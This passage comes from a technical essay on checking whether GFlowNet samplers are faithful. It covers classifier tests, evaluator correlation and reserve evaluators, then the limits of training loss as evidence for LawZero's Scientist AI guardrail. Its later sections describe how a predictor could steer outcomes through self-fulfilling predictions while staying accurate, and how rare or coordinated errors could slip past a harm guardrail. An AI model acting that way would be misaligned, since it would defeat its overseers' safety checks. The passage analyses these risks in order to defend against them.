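The bound is loose for the easy target, but it still shows that the reference samples are usable, since it puts them within a total variation distance of 0.13 from the posterior. A GFlowNet at most 0.05 from the reference samples is therefore at most 0.18 from the posterior. For the other two targets, the bound correctly indicates that the samples are poor, even though there are only 49 cells.

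Real data don't come with an exact posterior draw. The 2016 paper proposes estimating the model's general settings, such as the noise level, from the real data and simulating a data set with those settings. The developer computes the bounds on the simulated data, then checks that forward runs behave similarly on both data sets. Grosse and colleagues know of no rigorous test for that similarity, so applying the simulated result to the real data relies on a judgement by analogy.

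The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Drawing a thousand reference samples, each through a thousand intermediate distributions, takes about a million Monte Carlo moves, and every new data set needs its own run. But the extra implementation can help catch programming errors. While applying the method, Grosse and colleagues found a bug in WebPPL, one of the two probabilistic programming languages they studied.

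### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

Once reference samples are available, a classifier can compare them with the sampler's output. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, is the usual citation for this approach.

1. Collect equal numbers of objects from the sampler and the reference, and label each object with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set half aside.
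3. Train a classifier on the other half to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the half that was set aside.

If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. Otherwise the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is their total variation distance. A true accuracy of 60% therefore means that the distance is at least 0.2.

An accuracy near 50% proves much less, since the classifier may be too weak to find the difference. Detecting small errors also takes a lot of data. For the sampler that swapped C and D, the best possible accuracy is 55%. Detecting this sampler's error 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 620 test objects. For a distance of 0.01, it takes about 62,000.

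The classifier's probabilities contain more information than its accuracy. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that the odds of the two labels, multiplied by a known constant, equal the ratio of the two distributions. With equal numbers from each source, an ideal classifier gives C a 2/3 probability of coming from the reference and D a 1/3 probability. These probabilities show which outputs differ in frequency between the two sources, as well as that the sources differ.

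The difference is large when the sampler almost never produces an object that should make up 10% of its output. Among 1,000 test objects, the object would appear about 50 times, always from the reference. If the distributions were equal, a split that one-sided would occur about once in $10^{15}$ tests, yet overall accuracy would be only about 55%.

A classifier can show that a sampler's output differs from the reference samples, but not which of the two is wrong. If the reference samples come from a distribution that is 0.13 from the target in total variation, a classifier could distinguish even a faithful sampler's output from them with 56.5% accuracy. Training the classifier usually takes fewer resources than obtaining good reference samples.

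For samplers that take data as input, simulation-based calibration produces simulated pairs of hypothesis and data, which are exact reference samples and take little computation. The classifier has to distinguish these pairs from ones in which the sampler supplied the hypothesis. If a sampler ignored the data, its pairs would be easy to recognize. The test doesn't use the reward code, so it can also detect a reward that uses only half of the observations.

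### An evaluator that trains the sampler

In some GFlowNet research, "evaluator" means a part of the training procedure. Niu and colleagues train the forward policy to reduce the KL divergence between the sampler's trajectories and those of a faithful sampler with the same backward policy. Their evaluator is a network V(s) that estimates how the policy is doing from each state s onwards. Its correct value is

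$$V(s) = \log F^*(s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(P_F(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_B(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $F^*(s)$ is the flow through s in the faithful network, and the divergence measures how differently the two samplers continue from s. At the empty state, $F^*$ is Z, so V equals log Z minus the divergence for complete trajectories.

To learn V, they take the sub-trajectory residual and replace the learned flow F(s) with $e^{V(s)}$.

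The proof shows that V is correct when these residuals average to zero from every state under the sampler's own policy. This is a much weaker condition than requiring them to be zero on every trajectory, so V can be exactly correct for a bad sampler. For the sampler that swapped C and D, the correct V at the empty state is the lower bound on log Z computed from its importance weights, which is about 0.07 below the true value.

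Each training round has three steps.

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the sampler.
2. Update V to reduce its squared residuals on the batch, with the forward policy frozen.
3. Update the forward policy on the same batch, making steps more likely if they led to better results than V predicted.

This helps because a single batch gives a noisy estimate of which steps to encourage, and V carries over information from earlier batches. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, methods with a learned evaluator ended closer to the target than ordinary sub-trajectory training or a method that used only the current batch. Learning V from balance residuals was faster and more stable than the earlier way of learning it, although both ended at similar distances from the target. On the grid with 262,144 cells, the two ways of learning V performed similarly. Each comparison used five runs.

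V would be weak outside evidence about the sampler. It has its own weights, but it learns from the same trajectories and reward code, and its output directly determines the sampler's updates. One version also trains the backward policy together with V, which changes the distribution that V compares the sampler with. Because the squared loss penalizes the spread of the residuals as well as their average, the V with the lowest loss can differ from the correct one while the sampler is still wrong.

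The most serious weakness is that V may not be trained on regions the sampler rarely or never reaches. The grid experiments used 2,000 batches of 128 trajectories, or 256,000 in total. If a sampler produced an important object once in a million draws throughout training, there would be a 77% chance that V never trained on it. Even a perfect V wouldn't be enough to detect the problem, because turning V into a divergence requires the true Z. Niu and colleagues don't offer V as proof of faithfulness, and they measured their results by other means.

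### When two evaluators miss the same faults

Using two evaluators helps less if they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each misses a fraction p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The fraction that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

For two evaluators that each miss 10%, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first evaluator's misses that the second catches |
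|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A crude evaluator can therefore be the better second check. If it misses half of all faults, but its misses are independent of the first evaluator's, the joint miss rate falls to 5%. That is slightly lower than the joint rate with a far more sensitive evaluator whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

On the protein data, the GFlowNet and a Markov chain Monte Carlo method may have failed in the same way. On the test where the exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet scored 0.700 and the Monte Carlo method 0.665. A developer who had only the Monte Carlo result for comparison might have been reassured by the GFlowNet's similar score, although both were well below the exact value. This may be because both methods build or change graphs one arrow at a time, which makes it hard to reach a good graph surrounded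 by poor ones. Grosse and colleagues also report Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different estimators of Z can agree closely and still be far from the true value.

Developers can estimate the correlation between the two evaluators' misses by planting faults. They could take a small problem with a known answer and make 200 faulty samplers, for instance by removing regions, counting the data twice or dropping the reward constraint. If each evaluator misses 20, both would miss about two of the same samplers if their misses were independent, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. The estimate covers only the kinds of faults developers thought to plant, and the kinds they didn't think of are probably the most likely to escape both evaluators.

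### Whether to train on the faults an evaluator finds

When an evaluator finds a missing region, the obvious response is to add objects from that region to the training data. As with held-out trajectories, this repairs the sampler, but the region no longer provides an independent test. If a project has 100 faults and the evaluator catches 90, the developer can repair all 90 and get a perfect result on the next run, even though the ten faults this evaluator can't catch remain.

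Developers should still repair the faults, but they then need to get their final evidence from another source. Three ways of managing evaluators have different tradeoffs.

Rotation uses a different evaluator in each round of development. It gives detailed feedback and works well when new evaluators are easy to build, as with classifiers trained on newly simulated data. But new data don't fix a weakness in the classifier's architecture, so the rotation should also include different methods. Over many rounds, the sampler may still adapt to everything the evaluators have in common.

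An evaluator held in reserve gives the cleanest final evidence because neither training nor selection has used it. It should share as little as possible with the other evaluators, and preferably be written by different people with its own reward code. It can't help during development, and if the developer uses its result to fix a failing sampler, the project needs another reserve evaluator.

Reporting only pass or fail keeps an evaluator useful for longer because each result reveals little about the test, as Dwork and colleagues explain in their analysis of test-set reuse. It also makes repairs harder, because the developer doesn't learn which region is wrong. Developers can still submit repeatedly, so an evaluator that passes 10% of faulty samplers also needs a limit on submissions.

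Developers could combine the three by rotating the evaluators that are easy to rebuild and training on the results, while a separate team runs a stricter evaluator that returns only pass or fail for a fixed number of submissions. The reserve evaluator would then run once, on the version people intend to use. Few projects would have the resources to do this for every sampler, and a small team may have no outsider to write the second reward code. In that case, separate data and a rule against selecting on the final score are probably the best places to start, since neither requires another team.

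## Residuals as evidence in a safety argument

How much evidence a developer should gather depends on how people will use the samples. If a skewed sampler suggests molecules for a chemist to test, it wastes some laboratory work. It could do more harm under Scientist AI, a proposal to make advanced AI safe by building systems that estimate Bayesian posteriors and have no goals of their own.

### Scientist AI and its training objective

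*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the observations, weighted by their posterior probability. An inference machine combines these theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. It keeps no memory between questions. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

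According to the world model, each answer to a question has a single correct probability, and the training objective reaches its global optimum when the network outputs that probability. At the optimum, the network cannot give a different answer in order to influence the world. But the paper expects a trained network to fall short of the optimum, so its approximation error could still conceal a preference. The plan is to reduce the error with more computing power and to put confidence intervals around the estimates.

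Under the proposal, the inference machine could build on GFlowNets, which makes the balance loss a candidate training objective. A developer who trained with this loss would probably want to cite small residuals as evidence that the approximation error is small.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later overview by Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes the parts as a generator and an estimator. It argues that only the estimator has to be neutral. It is acceptable for some of the generator's hypotheses and arguments to be misleading or self-serving, because the estimator judges them before they can have any effect. The overview compares this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

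This protects against bad arguments better than against missing ones. Suppose a GFlowNet samples the theories, and one theory with a posterior probability of 10% implies that an action is 90% likely to cause harm. Under all the other theories, the chance is 0.1%. The correct estimate is about 9%, but if the sampler almost never produces that theory, the average over its samples will be about 0.1%, even if each sampled theory is judged correctly.

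### A safety theorem that does not depend on a small loss

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the proposal into a formal argument about the predictor, the part that estimates probabilities. They require an objective J that is zero for the exact posterior and positive for every other predictor. They don't give a formula for J, and their proofs don't use balance residuals. GFlowNets appear only in their citations, one of which presents Deleu and colleagues' work on causal graphs as an early implementation.

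A balance loss could meet their requirement if it covered every trajectory and the learned total were free to adjust. The loss value in a training log usually doesn't meet it, as the four-object example showed.

The safety argument has four steps.

1. The designers name a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down.
2. Before releasing an answer, separate code asks the predictor how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding the answer. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the code withholds it.
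3. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, $A_{\text{safe}}$. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this judgement.
4. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

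The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most this product, so the average over bands is too. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band and training can raise that share up to a thousandfold, the bound is one in a million.

The two constants cause nearly all the difficulty. When the initial share is one in a billion, training can't raise it by more than a factor of a billion, so a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ always exists in this example. But if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is one billion, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem is useful only if someone can show that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is much smaller, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither constant can be computed directly in practice.

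The bound also doesn't tighten as the loss falls. It applies at every training step, and J only sorts predictors into bands. A developer therefore can't support this theorem by reporting a small loss.

Training error matters more for the accuracy argument and for a simpler fallback result. The fallback result is that the predictor approaches the exact posterior as computing power grows, so the deployed system becomes safe if the guardrail would be safe with the exact posterior. That condition is a separate assumption, because the effects of individually acceptable answers could add up. If 1,000 released answers each raised the log-odds of a harm H by 0.01 and the effects added, the probability of H would rise from one in a million to about 2%, even with zero training error.

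### From a small residual to a safety claim

A developer who built the predictor on a GFlowNet and cited its training loss would be relying on a chain of inferences.

1. The measured residuals are small.
2. The residuals are therefore small everywhere that matters.
3. The sampler is therefore close to the target distribution.
4. Its outputs therefore contain no hidden preference.

Reusing the loss weakens every step from one claim to the next.

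A small measured residual is evidence about safety-relevant questions only if the measurement gives those questions enough weight. Bengio and colleagues require the objective to give them a non-negligible weight, which they call $\tau_s$. The average loss on those questions can be as large as the total loss divided by $\tau_s$. With a total loss of 0.001 and a weight of 1%, the mean squared residual on safety-relevant questions could be 0.1. With a weight of 0.1%, it could be 1, which means a typical error by a factor of 2.7. For a GFlowNet that trains on its own trajectories, this weight also changes during training. A training loss offered as safety evidence is also the kind of proxy that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes when it likens Goodhart's law to overfitting, where performance on the training set is the proxy and performance in new situations is the goal.

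If the residuals are small on every trajectory, the earlier bounds show that the sampler is close to the target. But total variation distance, the usual measure of closeness, is poorly suited to rare harms. A distance of 0.01 allows the sampler's probability for any event to be off by one percentage point, so a harm with a 1% probability under the target could have a probability of zero under the sampler. A limit on the largest residual is more useful. If no trajectory residual exceeds 0.1 in size, the sampler gives every event at least 82% of its target probability, so the 1% harm would get at least 0.82%. The training loss can't provide this guarantee because it is an average, and a mistake in the reward code would not show up even in the largest residual.

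The loss squares each residual, which discards the sign, so a low loss doesn't show whether the remaining errors lean in one direction. Suppose a guardrail makes 100 judgements, each wrong by 0.1 in log-odds. The mean squared error is 0.01 whatever the signs are. If the signs are random, the errors will typically add up to about 1 in either direction, but if every error understates the harm, they add up to 10.

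A developer can look for this pattern by drawing backward trajectories from hypotheses that imply harm and from comparable ones that don't, then comparing the average signed residuals of the two groups. A wrong $\hat Z$ doesn't affect the difference. If the average is clearly lower for the harmful hypotheses, the sampler probably produces them too rarely. The test requires a list of harmful hypotheses that doesn't come from the sampler.

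A predictor with no error can still have a preference about outcomes, because releasing a prediction can make it true. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the released prediction, as long as that prediction lies between 25% and 75%, so any prediction in this range is accurate. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 without making a forecasting error by answering 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

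Their main safeguard is consequence-invariance. The training process must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, and it must treat two futures the same way if the prior doesn't distinguish them. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer towards 5, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. When several predictions would make themselves true, separate code chooses among them using explicit, audited criteria. A balance residual provides no evidence about whether that code chooses well.

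### Why averages are poor safety evidence

A low mean squared residual doesn't rule out large errors. A value of 0.001 could mean that every probability is off by about 3 percentage points, or that nearly all residuals are zero and a few are very large.

| Share of queries with an error | Size of each residual | Factor by which the probability is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
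| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.16 | 24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 22,000 |

The table divides 0.001 by the share of queries to get the squared residual, then takes the square root and exponentiates the result. If each residual translates directly into an error in one reported probability, a system that answers a million queries a day could give 100 answers a day that are wrong by a factor of 24.

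A single such error could cause harm. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of success, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the guardrail underestimated the chance of harm by a factor of 24, its estimate would be about 1.3%, and a system with a 2% threshold would release the answer.

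Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. They recommend wide margins for safety-critical uses. But if the real limit is 2%, a system with a margin wide enough for a 24-fold error would have to withhold every answer with an estimated harm above about 0.08%. That could make the system much less useful.

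Averages also distort the choice between predictors. Suppose predictor A has a residual of 0.03 on every query, and predictor B has a residual of 3.16 on one query in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Both have a true loss of about 0.001. On a test of 1,000 queries, B's measured loss will be exactly zero 90% of the time, so a developer who picks the predictor with the lower measured loss will usually pick B. If the developer chooses among B and 19 predictors like A, they will pick B about 90% of the time, compared with 5% if they chose at random.

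This affects the safety theorem too. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose checkpoints by metrics computed from the fixed training data, reasoning that these metrics carry no information about the effects of deployment. Choosing by the exact value of J would barely change the share of dangerous predictors within a narrow band, because predictors in the band have nearly the same J, but choosing by a measured loss can change it. If dangerous predictors resemble B, with their errors clustered on rare safety-critical questions, choosing among 20 candidates could make them up to 18 times more common. That increase would hardly matter if the initial share were one in a billion, but it means $C_{\text{bad}}$ has to account for what the test fails to cover.

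### Whether rare errors would be random or coordinated

LawZero is optimistic mainly because the harms it has in mind require many errors that fit together. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, and that training is therefore unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

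The formal paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful responses for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

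The other half of the argument is that training does not select for these combinations. The objective rewards agreement with the posterior, so a pattern of errors that favoured H would have to arise by accident. This is a good argument against the specific worry that training would reward a predictor for deceiving people. The loss would also penalize the errors themselves, to the extent that it covers the questions where they occur.

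The argument is weaker against errors with a common cause. If one predictor in a million has a single flaw that produces all 10,000 errors, the dangerous share is at least one in a million, however small it would be if the errors were independent. Ordinary flaws that involve no goal can cause such errors. For example, code that reads only half the observations affects every probability at once. Similarly, if a construction step shared by many trajectories gets too little flow, the sampler underproduces everything that depends on that step. This sharing helps a GFlowNet generalize, but it also makes its errors correlated.

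Bengio and colleagues' definition of a dangerous predictor covers such cases, because it depends on the effect on H and not on the cause of the errors. The question is whether the cases are as rare as the argument needs. An appendix derives a limit for an idealized setting in which a predictor's errors can point in d independent directions, all equally likely, and only m of the directions contribute to the harm. If v is the share of the total squared error that has to fall in the harmful directions, and v is larger than m/d, the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most

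$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\log\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

If 100 of 10,000 directions are harmful, about 1% of the squared error would normally fall in those 100. If the error is dangerous only when at least 5% falls there, the limit is below $10^{-89}$.

However, this result depends on the loss weighting all directions equally. Suppose the loss gives the harmful directions one hundredth of the weight of the others. Among predictors with the same loss, squared errors in those directions will then be about 100 times as large and make up about half of the total squared error. A typical predictor would exceed the 5% threshold, so the limit would no longer exclude anything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that the loss barely penalizes.

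A GFlowNet trained on its own output has many such directions, since it rarely visits some trajectories. LawZero's case for rare coordination and the case for trusting a small residual therefore both depend on coverage of the places where errors would matter. Poor coverage would undermine both arguments, so they can't fully support each other.

The paper proposes testing its assumption by training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Each observation is a whole trained network, so ruling out a dangerous share above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 networks without a failure. A less demanding test would check whether residuals or gradients can predict which networks in a group belong to a harmless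 stand-in for the dangerous set. If they can, training might favour that set too.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor from its scope. The wrongly released toxin answer could be a one-off honest mistake, so even a complete proof that coordinated errors are rare would not cover it.

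### Matching the evidence to the claim

Engineers in other safety-critical fields present this kind of reasoning in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A training loss is an average over the training distribution, so the developer still has to connect it to the application and environment.

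In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, test data should be independent of training data, and developers should consider dependence through patients, data acquisition and sites. The principles aren't binding, but they carry over well. Two trajectories that build the same object are dependent in the same way as two scans of one patient, and shared reward code can introduce the same error into both data sets, as a miscalibrated scanner would.

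The table applies these ideas to a GFlowNet. Each row adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Evidence to add | What the training loss can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Training works as intended | The loss with its exact formula, and the largest residual in each batch | Most of the evidence |
| One sampler is better than another | The plain residual on the same fixed trajectories for both, and an exact comparison on a small problem | A shortlist of candidates |
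| The sampler is faithful on a class of problems | New draws from the frozen sampler and from a reference, and a consistency measure that played no part in selection | Background information |
| The sampler is reliable enough for a guardrail | The largest errors on harm-related queries, separately written reward code, and a reserve evaluator used once | A reason to reject a sampler, but not to accept one |
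| The sampler has no hidden preference | The direction of the errors, and a structural argument that coordinated errors are rare | Very little |

The claim about guardrails needs the most careful planning, because ruling out rare errors takes so many draws. For a system that answers a million queries a day, a limit of one serious error a day corresponds to one query in a million. Showing at 95% confidence that the system stays below that rate would take about three million clean test queries. The developer needs far fewer if it tests only queries that concern possible harm. If one query in a thousand does, there are about 1,000 of these a day. Around 3,000 clean draws from that group would show, at the same confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand is badly wrong, which again means less than one a day. This works only if the developer can recognize harm-related queries and draw them as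 they would occur in use. It also requires a correct answer for each one, supplied by a reference that should not use the sampler's policies or reward code.

Reusing the training loss takes no extra computation, provides a signal at every update and can reveal many faults within minutes. It also lets a developer make day-to-day decisions while keeping the independent tests in reserve.

The difficulty of gathering separate evidence depends mostly on how long the reward takes to evaluate. Niu and colleagues' grid experiments used 256,000 training trajectories, so testing 3,700 new ones from the sampler would add less than 2%. Reference draws take more work. If each of 3,700 draws needed a thousand Monte Carlo moves, with one reward calculation per move, the total would be about 14 times the number of reward calculations in training. That is manageable when each reward takes a fraction of a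 millisecond, but impossible when each requires a laboratory experiment. A developer who needs laboratory experiments may have little evidence besides the training loss and a few spot checks. They could still use the sampler to suggest hypotheses for people to test, but they would not have enough evidence to use its probabilities to decide which actions are safe.
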